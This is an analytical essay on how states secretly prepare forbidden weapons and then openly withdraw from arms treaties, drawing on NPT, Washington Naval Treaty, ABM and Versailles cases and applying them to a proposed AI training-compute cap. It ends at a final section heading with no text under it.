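# Covert preparation followed by open withdrawal from arms limitation treaties

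## Secret preparation followed by open withdrawal

A state can sign an arms limitation treaty, secretly build forbidden capacity while claiming to comply, and then announce, once most of the work is done, that the limit no longer applies to it. Germany secretly rearmed in violation of the disarmament clauses of the Treaty of Versailles and publicly repudiated them in 1935. North Korea ran undeclared nuclear work while a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and completed its withdrawal in 2003. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, includes both among its four case studies of treaty violation, in all of which the cheating is beyond dispute and lasted for years.

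Many arms treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave under set conditions. The clause often requires a notice period between the party's announcement and its release from the treaty. The other parties can use that time to persuade the state to stay or to prepare for its departure. It is less clear whether a notice period protects them against a state that cheated by starting work on the forbidden weapon before giving notice. This question now also applies to AI, because a proposed treaty capping the computation used to train AI systems relies on a twelve-month notice period.

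### Breakout, sneakout and the hybrid

In a breakout, a state openly breaks or leaves an arms limit and races to acquire the forbidden capability, usually with facilities it has declared to inspectors. People often use the word loosely in arguments about Iran's nuclear programme. Henderson (2021), in *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, separates a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its NPT commitments, from a technical one, in which it reaches weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. The technical sense describes a race against time, which a notice period is supposed to influence.

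Sneakout means reaching a forbidden capability in secret while still claiming to comply. Acton (2014), in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, argued that this is what proliferators actually attempt. By his count, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, had found six countries in violation of their commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six had hidden activities they were required to report, and none had tried to seize declared material that was under inspection.

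The list is limited as evidence because it includes only states that the IAEA caught, and omits any programme that stayed secret. It is also little guide to how attractive breakout would be if inspectors watched declared sites less closely. Acton's own explanation is that they watch these sites very well. The US National Academies, in a study of how to monitor nuclear weapons and materials, likewise concluded that IAEA-style safeguards (inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has gone to weapons) should detect any significant diversion from declared stocks. So the narrower claim, that cheating moves to undeclared sites where inspection of declared ones is good, seems solid.

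North Korea, however, does not fit neatly into either breakout or sneakout. It hid its work, as Acton says, and then formally announced its withdrawal from the treaty. Covert preparation followed by exit combines the two routes. The state first builds in secret, then openly renounces the treaty before or once the capability is complete.

Combining secret preparation with open withdrawal gives rivals less time to respond than breakout does, and requires less time in hiding than sneakout. Suppose a weapon takes 36 months to build. If a state breaks out and does all the work in the open, its rivals have three years to organise sanctions or an attack. If it does the first 30 months of work in secret and then renounces the treaty, they have six months. If foreign intelligence services had a 10 percent chance of finding the programme in any given year, 30 months of concealment would carry a 23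 percent risk of exposure, compared with 65 percent for ten years. A finished capability can also be harder to hide than a half-built one, because an army has to recruit and hold exercises, a missile needs flight tests before its owners can trust it, and a weapon meant to deter has no effect until the adversary knows about it.

The hybrid also has a drawback. The announcement alerts every rival while the state may still have work to finish, leaving it exposed for a period that a completed sneakout avoids. The announcement is also not always planned. In *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, points out that North Korea gave notice in 1993 after the discovery of undeclared plutonium work, and completed its exit in 2003 after American officials had confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment. He writes of states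 trying to "cure" a violation by leaving the treaty. A state may therefore take this route because it judges the moment right, or because it attempted sneakout and failed. The other parties face much the same problem either way, except that after a failed sneakout they already know something about what the state has built.

### From secret building to response

The state first builds its capability in secret, and how far it gets depends on what it can hide and for how long. It then announces its withdrawal, either early, with much left to do, or late, with the capability nearly complete. The announcement starts the notice period if the treaty has one and the state chooses to respect it. The state then rushes to finish the work openly, during any notice period or after it. Finally, the other parties respond, and may bargain, impose sanctions, arm themselves or attack.

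What happens after the announcement depends mostly on remaining time, which is how long the leaving state still needs to reach the forbidden capability, and response time, which is how long the other parties need to agree on an effective reaction and carry it out. In the example above, suppose the rivals need nine months to respond and the treaty requires twelve months' notice. They would finish more than two years before the weapon is ready in an open breakout, but three months after it is ready in the hybrid case. In the hybrid case, the weapon is ready with six months of the notice period left. The state is still legally bound during those months, but it had already been breaking the treaty for 30 months before the announcement and may care little about one more breach.

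A longer notice period does not by itself change either duration. It can help if a legal deadline makes the other parties act faster, or if inspectors keep their right of access during the notice period and the withdrawing state honors it. How often those conditions hold has to be judged largely from past cases.

### What arms treaties restrict and who checks

An arms limitation treaty restricts what its parties may own, build, deploy or test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a review of nuclear agreements as a possible model for AI treaties, covers non-proliferation treaties such as the NPT, limits on the American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It expired in February 2026, and that April *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna disarmament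 research centre VCDNP, described the whole field as facing "significant and unprecedented challenges".

The activities a treaty permits matter here as well as those it forbids. The NPT does not prohibit enriching uranium under inspection. By 2014 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich it, and Acton reports that the American-led negotiators wanted no more than a few thousand of them running. A state with a large lawful programme has less left to build in secret, so the time it still needs can be short even before it violates the treaty.

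Other parties learn about violations through inspection and national intelligence, which have different weaknesses. Inspectors work with the consent of the state they visit. They count, measure, install cameras and take samples at places the state has declared, and they report to a body that all the parties recognise. Governments also use satellites, intercepted communications and informants, without the state's consent, to look for what it has left out of its declarations. But a government may be unable to publish this evidence without exposing its sources, and other governments may not believe it.

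Iran's enrichment site near Qom shows how detection is divided between intelligence agencies and inspectors. According to Acton, Iran resumed tunnelling into a mountain there in 2006 but did not declare the facility until September 2009, when Western intelligence agencies already knew of it and were preparing to reveal it. Until then, inspectors had no declaration pointing them to the site. Acton wanted to address this problem with wider inspection rights, such as blanket permission for the IAEA to take environmental samples at any publicly accessible place in Iran, since nuclear work leaks traces of radioactive material. Such rights help most when someone already suspects a particular location.

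### What a compute cap would limit

A compute cap limits the computation that may go into training one AI system. During training, computers pass huge quantities of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. One complete training process is called a training run. Its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, each of which is one FLOP. Developers train models on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Large developers keep thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with the necessary power supply and cooling. Chips differ in speed, so proposals count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

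The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with numerical thresholds for AI training and hardware. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft would cap any training run at 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring above 10^22. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10^23 FLOP. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, hardware worth very roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility.

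The threshold on clusters reinforces the threshold on training runs, because small clusters take years to complete a large run. An H100 performs at best about 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 16 chips need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 1,000 chips need about a month. A party could therefore cheat much faster with a hidden data centre than with a cluster below the threshold. Such a data centre would consist of undeclared compute, meaning AI chips that a party owns or controls but has not reported to the treaty's inspectors.

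The comparison with nuclear material is limited because chips have many lawful uses, and the same hardware can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next. By MIRI's figures, developers had already trained about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by 2025, which is ten times the proposed ceiling, so parties to such a treaty would already know how to exceed it. MIRI also expects better algorithms to reduce the computation a dangerous system needs, so its draft restricts some research as well as training runs. The draft uses the same two verification methods as nuclear treaties. Inspectors would have access to monitored sites and could examine suspect ones at short notice, and the United States and China would each commit to checking the other with its own intelligence services.

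### Where compute diplomacy stood in December 2026

Treaties capping training compute exist only as drafts, and as of early December 2026 the two governments whose signatures would matter most were discussing something much more limited.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported from a Chinese foreign ministry briefing. In September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, noted that the proposal left out controls on chip exports. Days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On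 AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. They match closely, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. Both texts describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, with another round due in November.

The reported US-China AI plans include no limits or inspections. Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a notification mechanism, not talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents merit a warning. Bessent described somewhat wider aims in a November speech, including an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian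 state outlet.

The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November did not bring a compute treaty closer. Beforehand, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. This is the closest they have come to a shared restriction, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge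 of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules by restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that two Chinese ministries objected. Such rules constrain Chinese computing capacity, but the United States imposes them alone, and they neither limit American training nor give China a right to inspect it.

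Proposals inside the United States went further than the diplomacy. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require safety tests, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) contrasted this with a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI outright. Both proposals are for domestic law and would not bind China.

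*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* suggested in 2023 that states would probably accept less burdensome verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security ranked low among their priorities, and that this might change as the risks grew more pressing. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, published in The Korea Times on 3 December 2026, reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet within days for the fourth time that year. The subject was by then on the leaders' agenda, but they had not yet agreed on any inspections. Evidence on how a notice period works against a cheat therefore has to come from older treaties, starting with their withdrawal terms.

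## Withdrawal clauses and what a notice period is for

Article X.1 of the NPT gives every member the right to leave on three months' notice, subject to conditions. Nielsen and Simpson (2004), in *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History*, traced the clause to Article IV of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, under which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up all nuclear tests except those underground. The NPT's drafters kept that article's wording and added two duties. A withdrawing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and it must state its reasons.

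### Article X.1, phrase by phrase

A party withdraws "in exercising its national sovereignty". The Soviet Union had thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary because it believed a state can always leave a treaty, and it worried that a written procedure would imply there was no other way out. American negotiators insisted on a clause, saying the Senate would not ratify the treaty without one. Nielsen and Simpson read the result as a compromise because the sentence opens with the sovereign right the Soviets cared about and then sets conditions on its use.

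The withdrawing state must cite "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The British and American draft of the test ban was more specific. It listed the grounds for leaving, such as another party's violation, or a test by an outside state that endangered the withdrawing party. It would also have let that party call a conference to assess the situation. Bunn and Timerbaev, who both helped negotiate the NPT, write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the list was removed because Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko did not want the text to hint at China, which was expected to stay outside the test ban and tested its first bomb in 1964. The negotiators settled on a general phrase and dropped the conference.

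The vagueness was useful again when the NPT's drafters needed West Germany and Italy to join. Both governments feared that NATO might dissolve and wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. US Secretary of State Dean Rusk named the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify leaving. Nigeria proposed a longer list that would have covered a regional rival's refusal to join. Burma wanted to add the nuclear powers' failure to disarm, but neither proposal changed the text.

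A state may leave "if it decides" that events have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country, so it judges its own case. Egypt had argued that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" and should depend on another state's breach of the treaty or supply of nuclear weapons. Brazil wanted a looser standard that would have allowed a state to leave over circumstances that might arise and might affect its interests.

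How much freedom this leaves is still disputed. At an NPT review conference in 2005, the United States described withdrawal as a sovereign right, apparently for any reason. Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicts the American position in the negotiations, and that the Security Council and the other parties may judge whether the stated reasons are good enough. Nielsen and Simpson argue more cautiously that the Council can review and judge the grounds but cannot veto the withdrawal. The two views are closer than they look, because the power that Bunn and Timerbaev say the Council could use to delay or prevent an exit comes from its authority under the UN Charter to act against threats to peace, not from Article X. Using that power takes nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a withdrawing state that has the support of one permanent member is unlikely to be stopped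 this way.

Brazil objected to notifying the Council, since some of its members might not belong to the treaty. The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the other parties should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself. Romania wanted to delete the statement of reasons because it considered them the withdrawing government's own affair. Nielsen and Simpson think the requirement to give reasons puts a burden of proof on that government and gives diplomats something specific to answer. That seems right, but the burden is light, because a government that has been cheating can write a statement about a hostile neighbour as easily as an honest one can.

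The three-month notice period attracted the least argument. The drafters took the figure from the test ban, and Mohamed Shaker, the Egyptian diplomat who wrote the standard history of the negotiations, reports no notable objection to it. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, the period would give Council members time to consult, to find out what the withdrawal would mean, and to negotiate a resolution. The figure is therefore an estimate of how long diplomacy takes, and nothing in either account suggests that anyone derived it from the time it takes to build a bomb. Nor does either account suggest that anyone asked whether a period written for atmospheric tests, which other countries can detect from far away, suited a treaty about work that a state can hide for years.

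Nielsen and Simpson also found that the negotiators had mostly discussed states leaving because another party had violated the treaty or an outsider had done something alarming. They gave little thought to a state that left without such provocation. The negotiators pictured the state giving notice as the injured party, but a state that prepares covertly and then withdraws has itself cheated.

### Notice periods in seven treaties

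The treaty texts set very different periods. The depositary is the government or official that keeps a treaty's records and passes on notices.

| Treaty and article | Notice period | Who receives the notice | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (1968), Article X | 3 months | All other parties and the Security Council | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | 90 days | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the Security Council | Yes |
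| START I (1991), Article XVII | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972), Article XV | 6 months | The other party | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Article XVI | 1 year | The depositary governments | No |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | 12 months, and longer for a state at war when they end | The depositary | Yes |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922), Article XXIII | 2 years, ending no earlier than 31 December 1936 | The US government, which informs the others | No |

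Secondary lists of these periods are not always reliable. For example, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives the NPT's notice period as six months.

Notice periods are not longer for more dangerous weapons. States may leave the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties after about three months, while the naval powers of 1922 had to wait two years before they could build larger battleships. Notice periods also do not match the time needed to build the banned weapon, except perhaps in the naval case, where a battleship took around four years.

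The NPT's three-month notice period is short by the standards of treaties in general. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied exit terms across a sample of international agreements, and Finke reports that a notice period of four months falls at the 28th percentile of the 86 they analysed. Roughly seven in ten of those agreements therefore had a period at least that long. There is no settled norm for notice periods. The international law of treaties supplies a default of twelve months for some treaties that are silent on the matter, but Huysmans and Crombez (2016), in *Exit Clauses*, note that more than half the agreements in a later sample of Koremenos's depart from it. These figures show what negotiators usually accept, not how much time the parties to an arms treaty would need.

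### Time to react against a tolerable exit

A withdrawal clause serves two conflicting purposes, which *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes for environmental treaties, drawing partly on Koremenos and Nau. The right to leave is a form of insurance, since a government is more willing to join if it can withdraw when other members leave or circumstances change. A long notice period protects those who stay by making sudden opportunism harder.

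Most governments evidently want the insurance that a withdrawal clause provides. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent of the agreements in her sample. Only 13 agreements, around 6 percent, had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause (which suspends obligations without ending membership) and no limit on their duration. She argues that details such as the notice period keep states from abusing this flexibility. The NPT's history supports the view that states value withdrawal clauses as insurance. Its drafters included the clause partly as a concession to West Germany, Italy and other states without nuclear weapons, which did not want to make an indefinite promise while the nuclear powers made no matching promise to disarm.

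A longer notice period weakens this insurance. Suppose a state's neighbour has just tested a nuclear weapon. The state might tolerate three more months of restraint, but not two years. A government that foresees this problem could refuse to join, or it could join and keep a secret programme in reserve. In the second case, the longer period would have encouraged the conduct it was supposed to deter.

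The burden of a longer notice period also falls mainly on honest states. The weapon in the earlier example needs 36 months of work. A state that complies until its withdrawal takes effect and then starts work has the weapon 39 months after announcing its withdrawal if the notice period is three months, and 60 months after if it is two years. A state that has already done 30 months of the work in secret, and continues during the notice period, has the weapon six months after its announcement in both cases.

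A longer notice period helps against a state that is cheating mainly by prolonging inspections, which depend on the state remaining legally bound after it announces its withdrawal.

### What the law requires of a state that leaves

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out the general rules. Under Article 54, a party may withdraw as the treaty itself provides, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. Helfer (2012) explains in *Terminating Treaties* that an attempt to withdraw that does not meet the treaty's conditions has no legal effect. The state remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. A government therefore cannot shorten a notice period by declaring that it has already left.

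Article 56 covers treaties that contain no exit terms. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give twelve months' notice. The rule followed a disagreement in the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the convention. Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed in 1957 that silence should generally mean no unilateral exit. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type, and in 1963 he put disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. The Commission adopted neither proposal outright, and Helfer reports that scholars and governments still disagree about which treaties imply a right to leave. On Waldock's view at least, leaving the withdrawal clause out of an arms treaty would bind its members more tightly. But they would also lose the insurance that the clause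 provides, and practice under Article 56 has been uneven. The United States, for instance, left a protocol on consular disputes with apparently immediate effect.

Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. Scholars disagree about whether this is usable in practice. A state also may not rely on a change caused by its own breach of the treaty. Article X.1 of the NPT has no such exclusion, so its text alone would not stop a state whose secret programme provokes threats from its neighbours from citing those threats as extraordinary events.

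Under Article 70, unless the treaty provides otherwise, a withdrawing state is released from its obligations on the date its withdrawal takes effect, which under the NPT is three months after notice. Until then all its obligations continue, including the duty to accept inspections. Article 70 also preserves rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010) accordingly lists continuing responsibility for earlier violations among the legal consequences of exit.

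Suppose a state secretly builds an enrichment plant, runs it for two years, gives notice under the NPT and keeps it running. When the three-month notice period ends, the state has broken the treaty for 27 months and remains answerable for all of them. Only new work after that date is lawful under the NPT. It is much less clear what remedy the other parties can demand, in particular whether they could insist that the state dismantle the plant. Several governments proposed firmer rules on this in 2005.

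### Japan's two years' notice

Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty is the best-known case of a major power serving out a long notice period. The treaty limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It capped each battleship at 35,000 tons and its guns at 16 inches, and allowed Japan about three-fifths of the American or British battleship tonnage. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of smaller warships and stopped the three largest navies from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. Japan's naval leaders resented the ratio and wanted equality. The Japanese government gave notice on 29 December 1934, and the Washington limits lapsed for all five powers on 31 December 1936.

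Japan had been cheating for some time, though on a modest scale, and neither treaty gave anyone the right to board a ship and check. Several of its heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton treaty limit by roughly a tenth. It declared the four Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons each, but the design came to about 9,500 and the finished ships were even heavier.

Convertible designs probably mattered more, and they were harder to call violations. The Mogami class entered service as light cruisers with 6-inch guns, because Japan had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers. Its designers had planned the gun mountings to accept 8-inch turrets, which the navy installed in 1939 and 1940. The navy also built fast auxiliary ships convertible to aircraft carriers. Two of these, laid down in 1934 and 1935 as Tsurugizaki and Takasaki, became the light carriers Shoho and Zuiho. Before conversion, they did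 not count toward the treaty limits on carriers. Much of the preparation for exceeding the limits was therefore visible in the harbour to foreign observers, who could see the hulls without knowing the plans for them.

The navy planned its largest ships in secret. In October 1934, two months before the notice, the Naval General Staff asked for a battleship with guns of about 18 inches. Designers worked through about two dozen versions during the notice period and settled on the final one in March 1937. Japan laid down the first ship, Yamato, that November, more than ten months after the treaty lapsed. Yamato displaced over 60,000 tons and entered service in December 1941, almost seven years after the notice.

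The other navies used the two years partly to negotiate. The treaty obliged its members to hold a conference within a year of any notice, and they met in London in December 1935. Japan walked out the following month when the others refused it equality. In March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that kept the 35,000-ton limit and lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches. Under the new treaty, the gun limit would return to 16 inches if Japan had not accepted the lower one by April 1937.

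Britain and the United States also prepared to build. Congress authorised a fleet up to the full treaty limits in March 1934, before Japan gave notice. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it was free to do so. The United States began its first new battleship in October 1937, eight days before Japan began Yamato, and gave it 16-inch guns because Japan had refused a lower limit. In 1938 the three Western powers raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons. They still did not know Yamato's specifications, because Japan hid its construction behind screens, and American intelligence long believed, wrongly, that the ship had 16-inch guns.

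Japan gave its rivals two years' warning and they used it, but the withdrawal clause probably deserves little of the credit. When Japan gave notice, the most important forbidden ship was only a set of requirements, and its design was not finished until after the treaty had lapsed. Japan might therefore have waited until 1937 to start building even if the treaty had not required it. Its secret violations had shortened the time it still needed to build some cruisers and small carriers, but hardly at all for battleships. The clause would have faced a much harder test if a navy had secretly built most of a battleship before giving notice, though a battleship is difficult to hide in a shipyard.

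### The American exit from the ABM Treaty

The United States left the ABM Treaty without a comparable secret build-up. The treaty restricted defences against long-range ballistic missiles so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and be protected from retaliation. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later, on 13 June 2002. In a public statement quoted by Finke, he said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The Pentagon had postponed several tests in October 2001 because they might have breached the treaty.

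Both governments used the notice period to bargain. In May 2002 they signed the Moscow Treaty, which committed each to reduce its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Bunn and Timerbaev think the treaty was probably one of the concessions the United States made in exchange for leaving the ABM Treaty, though the talks were private and this is an inference. Russia had few ways to prevent the withdrawal, but it got something in return for what it lost. Its parliament had already made approval of START II, another treaty on nuclear arsenals, conditional on the survival of the ABM Treaty, and on 14 June Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

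Workers broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska on 15 June 2002, two days after the treaty ended. They installed the first interceptor in July 2004, more than two and a half years after Bush's announcement. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads, far more than a few interceptors could stop, and it could follow the construction from the start.

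## Germany from 1919 to 1935: secret rearmament and public repudiation

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in June 1919 after losing the First World War, set detailed limits on German forces. It had no clause for leaving those limits, unlike Japan's naval treaties, which Japan could lawfully leave by giving two years' notice. German officers and officials evaded the limits for about fifteen years before Adolf Hitler renounced most of them in March 1935.

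### Limits without a withdrawal clause

Germany could keep an army of 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers, in ten divisions. The treaty abolished conscription and required soldiers to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not build up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of young men through the army. It dissolved the General Staff, which planned Germany's wars, and banned tanks, poison gas and military aircraft. The navy could have 15,000 men, six battleships, six light cruisers and 24 smaller warships, but no submarines.

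Germany had little say in these terms. Its delegation offered to accept their main ideas if Germany could join the League of Nations at once and other states gave up conscription within two years. The Allies answered that Germany must disarm first and unconditionally, according to the Office of the Historian's *Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, part of the US State Department's annotated text of the treaty. Allied leaders also agreed on a reply to their blockade council about what to do if Germany refused to sign, according to their minutes, which the Office of the Historian published.

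The Allies made one concession in the wording of the treaty's military clauses. The preamble, reproduced in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Versailles Treaty, Part V*, presents German disarmament as a way to begin "a general limitation of the armaments of all nations". Hitler later argued that the other powers had broken this promise first. Under the treaty, only the League could loosen the limits, and only after admitting Germany. Germany joined in 1926, but the League never changed them.

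### People, designs and factories

General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, trained the permitted 100,000 men as a cadre, a core of leaders around whom a much larger army could form. He also hid the work of the General Staff from Allied inspectors until 1923 or 1924 by spreading it across several offices. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, concludes that selective recruitment, discipline and effective command did far more for German strength before 1933 than any violation. These measures were lawful, and they saved time later because an army can train a conscript in months but needs years to produce an experienced officer or sergeant.

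The army could not lawfully train combat pilots or tank crews at home, so it trained some in the Soviet Union. A flying school at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, operated from 1925 to 1933 and trained roughly 120 fighter pilots and 100 observers. The Kama school near Kazan trained a few dozen tank officers between 1929 and 1933 and tested prototype tanks. Seeckt wrote in 1922 that the German government should not officially know of the dealings with Moscow, though Burns and Urquidi report that the leading ministers of each cabinet in the 1920s knew of the army's secret work in outline. The graduates were far too few to man an air force or a tank corps, but they had tried out machines and tactics and could teach others after 1933.

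The navy kept its submarine designers at work in the Netherlands by subsidising, from 1922, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, a firm in The Hague that designed submarines for foreign customers. A 1939 newspaper article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, identifies the firm's leading figure as Dr Techel, who had run submarine building at the Krupp shipyard in Kiel during the First World War. Scherff's *History of the German Navy 1919-1939* lists a boat built in Spain, a 250-ton boat in Finland, and training for German crews in both countries. The navy could therefore later order types that its engineers had already built and tested at sea.

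This work may not have violated the treaty, which forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany". Burns and Urquidi think that private firms making banned weapons abroad were probably using a legal loophole, even when the military subsidized them.

Industrial preparation became more systematic in 1928, when the German cabinet approved a five-year armament programme of about 350 million Reichsmarks to equip an emergency army of sixteen divisions. A second programme in 1932 budgeted about 480 million for the next five years and raised the goal to twenty-one divisions. Officials surveyed factories to estimate their wartime output and subsidised some arms makers to keep them operating.

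The secret programmes produced few weapons. In 1931 the army had ten tanks, which it could not lawfully own, and 70 military aircraft. It expected to need seven more years to give each regiment six anti-tank guns. As late as March 1933 its commanders reported enough ammunition for only fourteen days of war with Poland. The programmes mainly gave Hitler's government a plan, with suppliers and tested designs, that it could expand. In *German Rearmament and the West, 1932-1933*, Bennett (1979) used German military plans to argue that Hitler's arrival in January 1933 was not a radical break.

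Industrialists later claimed much of the credit. The Nuremberg tribunal, which tried German leaders after the Second World War, quoted a boast by the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp that years of secret work had let industry resume production for the forces "without loss of time or experience" (the passage is on PHDN, a French history website). Krupp had reason to exaggerate because he was describing his own patriotism to a German audience, and the ammunition stocks of 1933 suggest that factories still had a lot to do.

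### Secret money and stored parts

Secret rearmament also needed money that would not attract attention in a published budget. In the 1920s Captain Walter Lohmann of the navy ran a network of front companies, including a film business whose failure exposed part of the scheme in 1927. The navy closed the projects it could not defend and continued others from a special budget, with the government's tacit approval. Schuessler, a naval officer who had managed some of this money, reports in his secret account *The fight of the Navy against Versailles 1919* (1937) that the special budget grew greatly after 1933 with the help of job-creation credits.

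Hitler's government went much further with Mefo bills, named after a shell company that a few large industrial firms had set up with capital of only one million Reichsmarks. An arms maker delivered its goods and drew a bill, a written claim for payment, on the company. It could sell the bill to a bank for cash, and the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, guaranteed to buy it from the bank. Each bill nominally ran for three months, but its holders could renew it for up to five years. The government thus paid for weapons without showing the expense in its budget or the borrowing in its published debt. The total reached about 12 billion Reichsmarks by 1938. Only about 2 billion dated from before the spring of 1935, so the bills helped start rearmament in secret but financed much more of it after it became public.

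Storing finished parts separately was the most direct way to shorten the later work of rearming. In February 1932 Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, ordered crews to remove the torpedo tubes from a new group of fast motorboats and keep them in the naval arsenal, ready for immediate fitting. Only one boat at a time could carry its tubes, supposedly for testing, and it was not to anchor beside the others, where anyone could see that they were the same type. The order is in the trial records of the Nuremberg Trials Project at Harvard. The army did something similar with anti-tank guns. Troops exercised with wooden barrels on real steel carriages, and a British attaché estimated that soldiers could arm every unit in a few hours if the real barrels were in storage.

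### The first submarines of 1935

Germany's first new submarines are the clearest example of how storing parts could shorten the time needed to finish a weapon. A naval survey of September 1933 listed the manufacture of submarine parts among Germany's treaty breaches and noted that the parts were difficult to detect and that the navy could deny them if necessary. In June 1934, Hitler told Raeder to keep submarine construction completely secret. That November, Raeder suggested assembling six boats for a crisis he expected in the first quarter of 1935. Hitler promised to tell him when the situation called for it but never gave the order.

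Workers at Kiel began assembling the first submarine, U-1, on 11 February 1935, while Germany still claimed to respect the naval limits. In late April, the German government told Britain that it was building twelve small submarines. U-1 was launched on 15 June. On 18 June, Britain agreed in the Anglo-German Naval Agreement that Germany could have submarines, and the German navy commissioned U-1 on 29 June. By 27 September, the navy had a flotilla of six submarines and a tender, according to a press report from Kiel in Papers Past. The Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *Kriegsmarine Part I* notes that the agreement in effect retroactively approved part of a 36-boat building plan.

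U-1 took less than five months from the start of assembly to commissioning. The very similar Finnish boat, begun in 1931, was not launched until May 1933. If the navy had waited for the agreement and then worked at the Finnish pace, its first submarine would have appeared in about 1937. A yard working urgently could probably have built one faster, so this estimate probably overstates the time saved. The military gain was also limited, because six small coastal boats posed little danger to the British fleet.

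### After the inspectors left

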